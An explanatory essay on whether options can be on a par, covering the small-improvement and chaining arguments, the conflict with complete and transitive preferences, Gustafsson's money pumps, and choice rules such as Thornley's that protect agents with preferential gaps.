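# Parity between options and complete, transitive preferences

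## What does it mean for options to be on a par, and why does this clash with a complete ordering?

Two options are on a par when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, but they can still be compared. The usual examples are careers, works of art and ways of life, where each option has merits that the other lacks and neither seems better even after further thought. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argued that such cases are common and call for a fourth relation of value, in addition to "better", "worse" and "equally good".

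Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has no obvious place for a fourth relation. Its standard models describe an agent by its preferences and assume that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If parity is real, either this picture of a rational agent is wrong, or parity has to be represented somewhere other than in the agent's ranking.

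### Preference, indifference and gaps

Strict preference and indifference can both be defined from a single relation, "at least as preferred as", which decision theorists write ≽. An agent *strictly prefers* A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B and not B ≽ A. It is *indifferent* between them (A ~ B) when A ≽ B and B ≽ A. Indifference in this sense is demanding because the agent must rank the two options exactly level, so any small improvement to one makes it preferred. In Miriam Schoenfield's example, an agent is indifferent between a dollar bill and four quarters, but adding a penny to either side makes the agent prefer that side.

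In the remaining case, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A, and the agent has a *preferential gap*. It neither prefers one option nor ranks them as equal, and the gap remains after some small improvements to an option. A *sweetening* of an option is a version that is slightly better in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same; a *souring* is slightly worse in such a respect and otherwise the same.

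The standard agent's preferences satisfy two axioms. *Completeness* requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, so no pair can be left unranked. *Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Gaps hold between options, and a difference in kind between the goods is not enough to create one. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who may be exactly indifferent between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Another shopper may have a gap between the same two bundles, only because their preferences are different.

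The agent is idealised. It has stable preferences, knows all the choices ahead of it, and can reason without limits. The idealisation matters because people often fail to rank options out of haste, fatigue or confusion, and we don't need a new value relation to explain those failures.

Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, gave the best-known example in the 1980s, in which a person chooses between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose the law job pays p euros a year more than the clarinet job, and call the two options L(p) and C. The person prefers C when p is below 5,000, prefers L(p) when p is above 40,000, and has no preference for either when p is in between. Between two law jobs that differ only in pay, the person always prefers the better-paid one.

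### The small-improvement argument

The careers in the middle band are not tied with C. L(20,000), for example, is neither better nor worse than C. Raising its salary by 1,000 euros gives L(21,000), which is plainly better than L(20,000). If L(20,000) and C were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so L(21,000) would be better than C, which it is not. None of the three familiar relations therefore holds between L(20,000) and C.

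This is the small-improvement argument. In Chang's general form, A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good either. Each comparison must be in the same respect, which she calls the covering consideration (here, goodness as a career). Otherwise, "better" changes meaning partway through the argument.

The idea is older than the debate about parity. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, find a hint of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a version that R. Duncan Luce credited to Howard Raiffa in 1958. Ronald de Sousa brought it into philosophy in 1974 with the example of a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and 1,000 dollars. She prefers 1,500 dollars to 1,000, but she does not prefer 1,500 dollars to her virtue. De Sousa took her virtue and the money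 to be incomparable.

Perhaps, though, one career is better or the two are equal, and we cannot tell because careers are complicated. Donald Regan pressed this objection against Raz, arguing that a fully rational person would judge only that she is uncertain. Chang answers with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A more fragrant jasmine would taste better to her than the first jasmine, but still not better than the coffee. She has both drinks in front of her, and the only question is how they taste to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

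A sceptic can accept the drinks example but still doubt the same conclusion about careers, where nobody has that kind of final authority. Chang replies with the example of an appointments committee that has read everything two candidates have written, argued about it at length, and concluded that neither shows more philosophical talent. The members believe they have positive evidence that neither is ahead, rather than being unsure who is. If they are wrong, the sceptic must explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly. This shifts some of the burden of proof to the sceptic but doesn't settle the matter, since careful people do make regular mistakes.

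Her more abstract version does not rely on judgments about particular pairs. Suppose the lawyer's pay rises one euro at a time, from a level at which law is clearly worse than the clarinet to one at which it is clearly better. Suppose also that a single euro can never change a law career from worse to better. Then at some salary the law career is neither worse nor better. It can't be exactly as good as the clarinet either, because then fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single euro would change it from worse to better. The argument depends on the assumption about the single euro, which has led some philosophers to suspect that "better" is merely vague at the intermediate salaries.

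The objection from ignorance is weaker for preferences than for values, because an idealised agent may be unsure which career is better but is hardly unsure which it prefers. Regan's position must then become a claim about rationality, namely that a fully rational agent would have no middle band.

### Comparable or incomparable?

The small-improvement argument rules out three relations between the options without establishing another in their place. Raz did not propose another either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) takes from him the definition that two options are incommensurable when it is false that either is better and false that they are equal in value. Raz also called such options "incomparable". Law at 20,000 and the clarinet fit this definition.

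Chang objects that this assumes what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would call any two equally good things incomparable, because they had overlooked the relation of being equally good. Chang suspects that Raz and most others have overlooked another relation in the same way.

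Chang uses the *chaining argument* to show that some unranked options are comparable. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative either. A series of imaginary sculptors runs down from Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ends with a dreadful artist whom Chang names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far better. Chang claims that a small change in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and eventually with Michelangelo. Since Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but, by assumption, none of the three usual relations holds between them, a fourth relation must hold.

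Chang confines the principle about small steps to cases where we can balance one respect against another, because it fails where a fixed rule settles the comparisons. Suppose we may call one state of society better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Then a state in which you have 10 units of well-being and I have 9 is incomparable with one in which you have 9 and I have 10. If your 9 rises to 10, the second state becomes better, so one small step has changed incomparability into comparability. Chang also requires that the steps bring in no new kind of value. If a lawyer's salary rises from 82,000 dollars to 515,600, at some point the job also brings membership of the upper class, which may alter the comparison.

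Martijn Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects to the chain at the point where balancing begins. Suppose career A scores ten for salary and five for working environment, while career B scores five for salary and ten for environment. If A's salary score is cut to one, A is worse than B on both counts, so comparing them takes no weighing. Once the salary score is raised step by step past five, each career is better on one count, and comparing them requires trading salary against environment. Raz and Chang disagree about whether such a trade is possible, so comparability at the bottom of the chain is poor evidence of comparability at the top. Chang can start instead from a job that already pays slightly more than B and is far less pleasant. Boot replies that either the difference in pay is trivial enough to ignore, or the judgement that B is better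 already presupposes the balancing in dispute.

Luke Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, raises a different objection, that the chaining argument looks like a *sorites*, a puzzle that exploits vague words. For example, a person with one pound is not rich, and one more pound never makes someone rich, so nobody with a million pounds is rich. Each step seems undeniable only because "rich" has no sharp boundary, and "comparable with Mozart" may not have one either.

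Chang anticipated this objection and argued that hard cases are not borderline cases, since we settle the two differently. A coin toss is an acceptable way to decide whether to call a man with thinning hair "bald", but not whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, because people who differ over that have a real disagreement, with arguments on each side. Elson accepts this for the sake of argument but points out that it only counts against the view that Mozart and Michelangelo are a borderline case of "more creative". Someone could still hold that the two are definitely incomparable and that only the edge of the incomparable region, somewhere further down the chain, is vague. On that view, Chang's principle about small steps would be false but would seem just as compelling as it does.

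Suppose instead that the boundary between comparable and incomparable is sharp. Then one step in the chain takes a sculptor across it, which contradicts the principle. The argument would depend entirely on defending the principle, and the chain would add nothing. Elson concedes that he has not refuted parity, or even shown that the argument is definitely a sorites. To show that it is, one would already need to know that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. I think he is right to concede this, but his objection still succeeds, because the chain gives no one who starts out agreeing with Raz a reason to change their mind.

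We need an account of what parity is as well as a proof that it exists, and Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) gives such an account. She begins with evaluative differences, which can have both a size and a direction. When one dessert tastes better than another, the difference has a size and points towards the better dessert. When two are equally good, the difference is zero. Lemon sorbet and apple pie are both delicious, one tart and cold, the other sweet and warm. Chang says the difference between them points neither way but is not zero, unlike the difference between the sorbet and itself. Two options are *on a par* when the difference between them has a size but no direction. When they are incomparable, there is no evaluative difference between them, not even one of zero. A follower of Raz could reply that sorbet and pie differ in flavour, and that calling this a difference in value with a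 size assumes the comparability at issue.

Raz and Chang also disagree about what a person does when choosing. As Boot describes Raz's view, a person uses reason to determine which options are eligible, and uses the will to choose among eligible options that are incomparable. In Raz's example, wanting a pear can make it rational to choose it over a banana, even though the want was not a reason in the pear's favour when the two were compared. Chang objects that if the want belonged in the comparison from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it did not, he has changed the choice without saying so. She holds that selecting between incomparable things would fall outside rational agency, and that choosing a career plainly does not. Boot doubts that parity improves matters, since reasons leave the choice between options on a par just as open.

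The conflict with decision theory arises whichever of them is right, because on both views a sweetened law career is still not better than a clarinet career.

### The clash with a complete ordering

Suppose that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that it has the middle band described above. A contradiction follows in four steps.

1. The agent prefers neither C nor L(20,000). By completeness, it is indifferent: L(20,000) ~ C.
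2. The agent prefers neither C nor L(21,000). By completeness again, C ~ L(21,000).
3. Indifference includes "at least as preferred as" in both directions. So L(20,000) ≽ C and C ≽ L(21,000), and transitivity gives L(20,000) ≽ L(21,000). The same reasoning in reverse gives L(21,000) ≽ L(20,000). The agent is indifferent between the two law jobs.
4. But the jobs differ only in pay, and the agent strictly prefers the better paid: L(21,000) ≻ L(20,000).

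Any two salaries in the 35,000-euro-wide band produce the same contradiction, so an agent with a complete, transitive ordering can be indifferent between law and the clarinet at no more than one value of p. If there is such a value, the agent must prefer law when the salary is even a euro higher and the clarinet when it is even a euro lower.

One way out is for the agent to keep transitivity but give up completeness, which blocks steps 1 and 2. Chang's own conclusion suggests this approach, since she holds that a rational agent can have attitudes other than preferring X, preferring Y or being indifferent.

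One can also keep completeness and give up transitive indifference. The agent then counts as indifferent across the whole band, and step 3 fails. However, "indifferent" no longer means "exactly level", because an agent can remain indifferent between two options after one of them improves.

Alternatively, one can treat parity as a relation between the values of the options rather than a feature of the agent's preferences. The two careers may be on a par in value, perhaps because it is rationally permissible to prefer either, while the agent has a complete ranking and switches at a definite salary. Such an agent has no middle band, so the proof does not apply to it.

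The small-improvement argument is not enough by itself to decide among these. Philosophers usually assume transitivity and conclude that completeness fails. But Thomas Raleigh shows in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone who assumes completeness can start from the same three judgements about the careers and conclude, in as few steps, that transitivity fails. The judgements establish only that a person who makes them cannot satisfy both axioms, so a reason to keep transitivity has to come from elsewhere. It cannot come from what people ordinarily do, because a 2016 experiment by Messerli and Reuter, which Raleigh cites, suggests that most people would violate transitivity in such cases.

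In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) give the most exact account of which claims follow from which. They observe that sourings and neutral changes support arguments parallel to the one from small improvements. In their neutral case, a music lover cannot rank either Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009 or a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde* above the other. She enjoys Dylan's first and second concerts equally, yet she prefers the second to the opera because he sang a particular song that night.

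Each argument relies on a different part of transitivity, which they prove is both necessary and sufficient. For a sweetening, an agent that prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C must prefer A to C. For a souring, an agent that is indifferent between A and B and prefers B to C must prefer A to C. For a neutral variation, indifference must be transitive. The law example is a special case because the agent has no preference between the clarinet and either law job. Here the transitivity of indifference, which the proof above used, shows only that there is a gap at 20,000, at 21,000 or at both. The condition for sweetenings shows that there is one at 20,000, because an agent indifferent between the clarinet and law at 20,000 would have to prefer law at 21,000 to the clarinet, and this agent does not.

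Without any such condition, the small-improvement pattern does not imply a gap. An observer who knows only that the agent fits this pattern can always suppose that its preferences are complete and *acyclic*, meaning that its strict preferences never run in a circle. This is enough for choice in the ordinary sense of picking an option at least as preferred as every alternative. An agent that is indifferent between C and each law job can meet that standard by picking either C or L(21,000) when offered C, L(20,000) and L(21,000). So the argument does not show, on its own, that preferences are incomplete or that rational choice is impossible.

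Van Hees and colleagues then reverse the usual worry by considering a condition weaker than transitivity, called *Suzumura consistency*. An agent meets this condition if, whenever a chain of "at least as preferred as" leads from A to B, the agent does not strictly prefer B to A. The complete version of the law example violates it, because the chain runs from L(20,000) through C to L(21,000), which the agent strictly prefers to L(20,000). The version with gaps satisfies it, because there is no chain. If rational choice requires only Suzumura consistency, then the problem lies with the agent that insists on completeness.

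Much depends on that "if". The authors note that the condition excludes money pumps that rely on cycles containing a strict preference, where a money pump is a series of choices that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have kept for free. But an agent with gaps in its preferences might swap L(21,000) for the clarinet, and later swap the clarinet for L(20,000), without going against a preference at either step. It would end up in the same profession on 1,000 euros a year less.

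## Can an agent with gaps in its preferences be exploited?

A single choice cannot show whether an agent has a gap in its preferences or is indifferent. An agent of either kind may take either job when offered law at 25,000 or the clarinet, so an observer learns only that it does not prefer the job it turned down. The economist Michael Mandler showed that a sequence of trades can reveal the difference. Suppose an agent with law at 25,000 can swap it for the clarinet, and then swap the clarinet for law at 24,000. An agent with a gap can accept both trades. An agent that is indifferent between the clarinet and law at 25,000 would refuse the second, because it would prefer the clarinet to law at 24,000.

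A gap affects behaviour only through how the agent responds to small changes. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an agent that satisfies the standard theory, then replaces all its indifferences with gaps. The new agent is no easier to exploit than the old one, and for practical purposes the two are equivalent. He therefore stipulates that it must be possible to make at least one of the options worse without closing the gap.

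### A pump in two steps

Gustafsson calls this pair of trades the Single-Souring Money Pump and cites Chang's 1997 discussion of it. The pair costs the agent 1,000 euros a year, and repeating it costs more. An agent that started with law at 39,000 euros could switch back and forth between the two careers, losing another 1,000 each time it returned to law, until it was down to 6,000. It would then be 33,000 euros a year poorer without having made any trade that went against its preferences.

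The exploiter in these stories is only a device for testing whether the agent's preferences are rational. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money-pump argument as one that aims to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational because it could lead an otherwise rational agent into such a loss. The agent must know the whole sequence of offers in advance, since an agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational.

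The first example of this kind, from 1955, involves strict preferences that run in a circle. An academic prefers an assistant professorship at 6,000 dollars to a full professorship at 5,000, an associate professorship at 5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship. In Gustafsson's version, a dean charges 20 dollars for each change of contract, and after three changes the academic is back at the first offer and 60 dollars poorer. The academic wants every one of these trades, unlike the agent with the law job, who merely has nothing against either of its trades.

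The law pump therefore permits the loss but does not force it. In a forcing pump, the agent's preferences require each losing step. Here the agent may just as well keep the clarinet when the second offer comes, in which case the exploiter has exchanged one job for another and made no profit. Gustafsson concedes that a pump of this kind is not a plausible way to exploit anyone.

Martin Peterson's *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007) presents a money pump against parity that requires only that each swap be permitted. His central premise is that value guides choice. An agent may not choose a less valuable object over a more valuable one, but it may choose either of two equally valuable objects, and Peterson holds that the same is true of two objects on a par. Suppose a clarinet career is on a par with a law job paying 25,000 and also with one paying 24,000. The agent may swap the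 better-paid law job for the clarinet career, and then swap the clarinet career for the worse-paid law job. These permitted swaps leave it with a job that it was not permitted to choose over the one it started with.

Gustafsson objects that Peterson's case for the first trade assumes *myopic* choice, in which an agent judges each trade as if it were the only one. An agent that knows a second offer is coming may have reason to refuse the first. Peterson's premises could then all be true of single choices without making both trades permissible in sequence. To restore the argument, one would have to explain how a rational agent with foresight should treat a later choice that its preferences do not settle.

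### Which trade was the mistake?

Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to end up with law at 24,000 when one could have kept law at 25,000 for free. He calls this the Principle of Unexploitability. He then argues, in several steps, that the mistake lay in the first trade.

He begins with the *Principle of Rational Decomposition*: if an agent's sequence of choices is irrational but its beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. Otherwise the agent would have done nothing wrong at any moment, and a ban on the sequence could never guide the agent, because agents make choices one at a time.

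Wlodek Rabinowicz offered a counterexample. He describes the agent as undecided between two complete rankings, one that puts the clarinet above both law jobs and one that puts it below both. The first trade is an improvement on the first ranking and the second trade is an improvement on the second, but the two trades together are a loss on both, because both put law at 25,000 above law at 24,000. Gustafsson answers that the example, as stated, relies on myopic choice. Rabinowicz suggested repairing it by supposing that the agent wrongly expects to keep the clarinet. Gustafsson replies that a rule forbidding only the sequence would still give the agent no guidance at any moment. This reply repeats the argument that the example was meant to test, so a reader who finds Rabinowicz's description natural has little reason to give it up.

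The next principle, *Decision-Tree Separability*, holds that the rational status of the options at a point of choice depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach from there. By the time of the second offer, law at 25,000 is no longer available. The agent is choosing between the clarinet and law at 24,000 and has no preference between them, so it is not irrational to make the second trade and take the law job.

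The agent might avoid this result if it assumed that its earlier choices were rational. It would then reason that giving up law at 25,000 made sense only if it was going to keep the clarinet, so it must keep the clarinet now. Gustafsson rejects this because it gives weight to a sunk cost. The agent has already given up the better-paid law job, and he sees no reason why that should matter to a choice between the jobs still on offer. He adds that the agent would regret the first trade, in which it turned down a job it prefers to the one it now has. In the second trade it turned down only the clarinet, which it does not prefer to its current job.

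So if the agent makes both trades, the first is irrational. The last step extends this verdict to an agent that makes the first trade and then keeps the clarinet. According to the *Principle of Future-Choice Independence*, whether a choice is rational can depend on what the agent now expects to do later, but not on what it will in fact do. So if the first trade is irrational when the second follows, it is also irrational when the second does not. In 2016, Gustafsson had instead argued that giving up the law job would have been permissible if the agent had gone on to keep the clarinet. He now finds that view implausible because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on future events.

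The resulting rule of precaution is that an agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a soured version of that option and something it does not prefer to the soured version. Gustafsson also defends a more general rule, with an argument he calls slightly less conclusive. Under this rule, an agent should avoid a path that could, through choices that are not irrational, lead to a loss and could not lead to a gain. In the two-step pump, giving up law at 25,000 could lead to law at 24,000, which is worse, or to the clarinet, which is not better, so a cautious agent keeps law at 25,000.

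The rule allows someone with a law job at 25,000 to leave it for the clarinet if she will get no other offer. Oddly, it forbids her to leave if she knows that a firm will later offer her a law job at 24,000, even though she could turn the firm down.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Precaution protects the agent from the two-step pump because it can keep a safe option. In 1988, Peter Hammond described a variation without one. The agent first chooses which of two later choices to face. One is between the clarinet job and law at 24,000, and the other is between law at 25,000 and a worse clarinet job, say one with a longer commute. Whichever it picks, it may end up with a worse version of a job when it could have had the better one. As before, nothing forces the loss, and the exploiter may gain nothing from it.

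Gustafsson's own pump uses the agent's caution to force the loss. The agent holds law at 25,000 and knows that it will receive up to four offers, in the order below. Accepting an offer ends the sequence, and refusing it leads to the next one.

| Node | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law at 24,000 | Node 2 |
| 2 | Law at 23,000 | Node 3 |
| 3 | The clarinet | Node 4 |
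| 4 | The clarinet with a longer commute | Law at 25,000 |

The agent has a preference gap between either clarinet job and any of the law jobs. It prefers higher pay among the law jobs and a shorter commute between the two clarinet jobs. If it refuses all four offers, it keeps law at 25,000 and pays nothing. An agent with foresight uses *backward induction*. It starts at the last offer and works backwards, using its predicted choice at each node to predict its choice at the node before.

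- **Node 4.** The agent has no preference between law at 25,000 and the soured clarinet job, so neither choice is irrational.
- **Node 3.** If the agent accepts, it gets the clarinet with the short commute. If it refuses, it may end up with the long commute, which is worse, or with law at 25,000, which it does not prefer to the clarinet. There is a possible loss and no possible gain, so it accepts the clarinet.
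- **Node 2.** The agent predicts that refusing will lead to the clarinet. It has no preference between the clarinet and law at 23,000, so neither choice is irrational.
- **Node 1.** If the agent accepts, it gets law at 24,000. If it refuses, it may end up with law at 23,000, which is worse, or with the clarinet, which it does not prefer. It accepts law at 24,000.

The agent has paid 1,000 euros a year for nothing, and this time its preferences and the rule of precaution together required it to. At node 1 it disregards law at 25,000, because it could get that option only by refusing the clarinet at node 3, which the rule forbids.

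This reasoning seems to assume that the agent would stay rational at node 4, which it can reach only by making an irrational choice. Gustafsson shows that a weaker assumption is enough: the agent stays rational, and expects to, at any node it can reach without making irrational choices. Suppose it could rationally reach node 4. Then the reasoning above makes refusing at node 3 irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Next, suppose it could rationally get as far as node 3. It would accept the clarinet there, so node 2 would be open, and precaution would make refusing at node 1 irrational, which is another contradiction. Finally, suppose it could rationally get only as far as node 2. It would have to accept law at 23,000 there, so refusing law at 24,000 at node 1 would mean choosing a lower salary. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational in every case.

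The pump also depends on assumptions about the preferences themselves. It works only if the gaps survive souring, or slight worsening, on both sides, since it worsens the clarinet as well as the law job. Gustafsson defends this as a requirement of rationality, the *Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity*. He argues that a gap reflects some perplexity about how to compare two options, and that if the perplexity remains when one option is made slightly worse, it should also remain when the other is. A possible exception is a gap between existing and never existing, because it is hard to see how never existing could be made slightly worse. He sets such cases aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that could arise in decisions the agent might face. The assumption is plausible for the two careers, since if a difference of 10,000 euros a year does not settle the choice, a longer commute is unlikely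 to.

The argument also works only if the four offers are possible, though nobody has to make them. And it depends on the principle that preferences are irrational if they would compel an otherwise rational agent to accept such a loss in some possible situation.

The money-pump argument for completeness does not need any of the other axioms of the standard theory, but Gustafsson's argument for transitivity relies on completeness. Gustafsson's earlier paper *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, which uses the same two careers, argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences. A successful defence of gaps would therefore save parity from one objection and also remove a premise from the money-pump case for the rest of the theory.

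Even if the argument succeeds, completeness may demand less than it first appears to. Gustafsson does not think rationality requires an agent to have considered every pair of options, which no one has done. On his account, an agent has a preference if they are disposed to rank the options in a certain way if they were to compare them. He compares this to a calculator, which has a procedure for adding any two numbers and does not need to store every sum. An agent with complete preferences needs a procedure that always returns a ranking, including for law at 25,000 and the clarinet.

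### Indifference that survives small sourings

The four-node pump works because small sourings leave the agent without a preference, whether we call that state a gap or indifference. It therefore still works if we keep completeness and give up transitive indifference, so that the agent counts as indifferent across the whole middle band. Gustafsson discusses a similar case in which a traveller is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston. The traveller remains indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar, but prefers the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar.

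One argument against such an agent derives a cycle of strict preferences from its indifferences. It relies on a case of the condition that van Hees and colleagues identified for sourings: if an agent is indifferent between two options and one gets slightly worse, the agent must prefer the other. The argument goes like this for the two careers.

1. The agent prefers law at 25,000 to law at 24,500, and law at 24,500 to law at 24,000.
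2. It is indifferent between the clarinet and law at 25,000. Law at 24,500 is a souring of law at 25,000, so the agent must prefer the clarinet to law at 24,500.
3. If it prefers the clarinet, it must prefer it by some margin. So there is a slightly soured clarinet job that it still prefers to law at 24,500.
4. It is indifferent between law at 24,000 and the unsoured clarinet, so it must prefer law at 24,000 to the soured clarinet.

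The agent now prefers law at 24,000 to the soured clarinet, the soured clarinet to law at 24,500, and law at 24,500 to law at 24,000. A pump with three offers forces it to pay. The agent holds law at 24,000 and knows it will be offered law at 23,999, then the soured clarinet, then law at 24,500. It would accept the last offer, but it prefers the soured clarinet to law at 24,500, so it would accept the second offer first. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave it with the soured clarinet. If it still prefers law at 23,999 to that, it takes the job at once and ends up with a euro a year less than if it had refused all three offers.

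A defender of intransitive indifference will reject the condition on sourings, since indifference that survives a souring violates it by definition. Gustafsson accepts that the argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove, and he offers a better one. If the agent's indifference survives sourings as a gap does, we can run the Precaution Money Pump again with indifference in place of every gap.

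The pump may be harder to resist in this form. An agent with gaps pays at node 1 because of the rule of precaution, which it might reject. Gustafsson notes that for an agent with complete preferences, that rule is equivalent to a *dominance* principle. Under this principle, it is irrational to take a path if every possible outcome of the alternative is at least as preferred as every possible outcome of the path, and some outcome of the alternative is strictly preferred to some outcome of the path. At node 1, the agent that calls itself indifferent ranks law at 24,000 at least as high as the clarinet and strictly above law at 23,000. Refusing could lead only to the clarinet or to law at 23,000, so accepting dominates refusing. An agent with a gap does not rank law at 24,000 at least as high as the clarinet, so the dominance principle does not apply to it.

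Treating parity as a loose kind of indifference therefore technically satisfies the completeness axiom but leaves the agent exposed to the same loss. Only exact indifference, where adding a single euro to either option would make the agent prefer it, gives the protection that Gustafsson attributes to complete preferences.

### Choosing well at the later node

An agent facing the four offers could refuse them all and keep law at 25,000. But it seems strange for the agent to give up 1,000 euros a year to guard against taking the longer commute at node 4, since that choice is entirely its own.

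The objection is stronger if the agent knows how it behaves when it has no preference. Suppose its habit in such cases is to keep what it has, so it would keep law at 25,000 at node 4 and refuse the clarinet at node 3. At nodes 1 and 2, it can predict that refusing will leave it with law at 25,000, which it prefers to law at 24,000 and law at 23,000. It therefore refuses every offer and ends up with the best-paid law job.

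Gustafsson considers the general form of this objection, in which an agent is certain that it will follow some tie-breaking rule. He answers that his argument for precaution does not depend on what the agent believes, so the agent's certainty does not weaken it. He suspects that the objection is appealing because of a related idea, that an agent certain it will follow a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to break it. If that were true, the later choice could be irrational and the argument for precaution would fail. But this idea contradicts Decision-Tree Separability, because the options still available do not themselves make it irrational to break the rule.

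This answer is consistent, but it faults even the agent with the settled habit, which loses nothing and never takes a job it likes less than one it passed up. Gustafsson's principles still rule out at least one of that agent's refusals, because a bad choice at the next node would not have been irrational either. That amounts to treating the agent's own future choice as a matter of chance. The caution makes sense for someone who cannot predict what she will do when her preferences don't settle a choice, but less so for an idealised agent that can. Such an agent has some reason to return to Gustafsson's 2016 view and judge the earlier choice together with the one that follows it.

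In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic proposed that the agent should avoid options worse than those it had already turned down. Gustafsson replied that his case consists of the money pump and a separate defence of Separability, and that this defence rules out the proposal. At the second trade of the two-step pump, law at 24,000 is not worse than anything still on offer, and under Separability the law job that the agent gave up should not affect its choice. The forum post *There are no coherence theorems*, by contrast, points out that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, need substantive assumptions, and argues that a crucial one is probably false.

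Gustafsson also observed that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify a rule that takes past options into account, because an agent can avoid these pumps by having complete preferences instead. But if such a rule would protect the agent equally well, the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify completing its preferences either. Moreover, complete preferences protect the agent only while its point of indifference stays the same. Gustafsson needs an independent reason to think that a law job the agent has already given up should not affect whether it now accepts a worse-paid one.

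## Can a rule for choosing protect the agent while the gaps remain?

The two-step pump takes an agent from law at 25,000 to the clarinet and then to law at 24,000. The agent could escape it without changing any preference if it had a rule for the choices its preferences leave open. The rule would have to block the losing trades, and it should never make the agent act against a preference it has.

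### Trade only for something better

The simplest rule, from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is that an agent should trade only when it strictly prefers the new option to what it already has. An agent with law at 25,000 does not prefer the clarinet, so it refuses the first trade and never gets to the second. It would also refuse all four offers in Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, since it prefers none of them to the job it holds.

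The rule does worse when the second offer is a raise. Suppose the agent can swap law at 25,000 for the clarinet, and then the clarinet for law at 26,000. Two free trades would raise its law salary by 1,000 euros a year, but under Wentworth's rule it refuses the first. Looking ahead does not help. The agent can predict that once it held the clarinet, it would refuse the raise, because it does not prefer law at 26,000 to the clarinet. So the first trade leads only to the clarinet, which it does not prefer to its present job.

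*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives a similar example with pizza. An agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If it starts with mushroom and can get pepperoni only by switching to anchovy first, the rule leaves it with mushroom.

Nobody exploits an agent that misses a raise, and Gustafsson does not treat a missed gain as a sign of irrationality. He describes an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's money. An agent that accepts every offer must hand all the money back and pay a penalty. Any agent that avoids the penalty must stop at some point and so miss a sure gain, even if there is nothing wrong with its preferences. There are only two job offers, however, and the agent can see a better-paid job that it could get for free. An idealised agent ought to be able to take it.

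### Remember what you turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a less restrictive rule. If the agent has turned down an option, it should not later choose another if it strictly prefers the one it turned down.

Thornley's rule lets the agent swap the law job at 25,000 for the clarinet. The agent must then refuse the law job at 24,000, because it has already turned down the better-paid law job, which it prefers. It ends up with either the clarinet or the original job, and neither is worse than anything it could have had. Gustafsson's rule of precaution forbids the first trade instead of the second.

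The rule also handles Hammond's variation, in which the agent has no safe option to keep. If the agent goes to the choice between the clarinet and law at 24,000, it has passed up law at 25,000, so it must take the clarinet. If it goes to the choice between law at 25,000 and the clarinet with a longer commute, it has passed up the clarinet with the shorter commute, so it must take law.

In the Precaution Money Pump, the rule changes what the agent can expect from itself:

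- **Node 4.** The agent has already refused the clarinet with the short commute, so it must refuse the one with the long commute. It keeps law at 25,000.
- **Node 3.** It can accept the clarinet, or refuse and be sure of law at 25,000. Either is allowed.
- **Node 2.** It has refused law at 24,000, so it must refuse law at 23,000.
- **Node 1.** If it accepts, it gets law at 24,000. If it refuses, it gets the clarinet or law at 25,000. Refusing can lead to something better and cannot lead to anything worse, so it refuses.

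Thornley's rule removes the long commute as a possibility at node 4, so under the general rule of precaution the agent should no longer pay at node 1.

Thornley also proved that his rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can use backward induction.

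1. The agent moves on. Since it knows what lies ahead and can predict its own choices, it must strictly prefer X to at most one of Y and Z. Otherwise it would have taken X.
2. Suppose it strictly prefers X to Y. The rule forbids Y, so the agent must choose Z.
3. This would go against its preferences only if it strictly preferred Y to Z. But then it would prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and so, by transitivity, X to Z.
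4. It would then prefer X to both Y and Z, which contradicts step 1.

In the law example, X is law at 25,000, Y is law at 24,000 and Z is the clarinet. The same reasoning works for longer menus. If the rule allows an option, it also allows anything the agent prefers to it, so the agent can never prefer a forbidden option to all the allowed ones.

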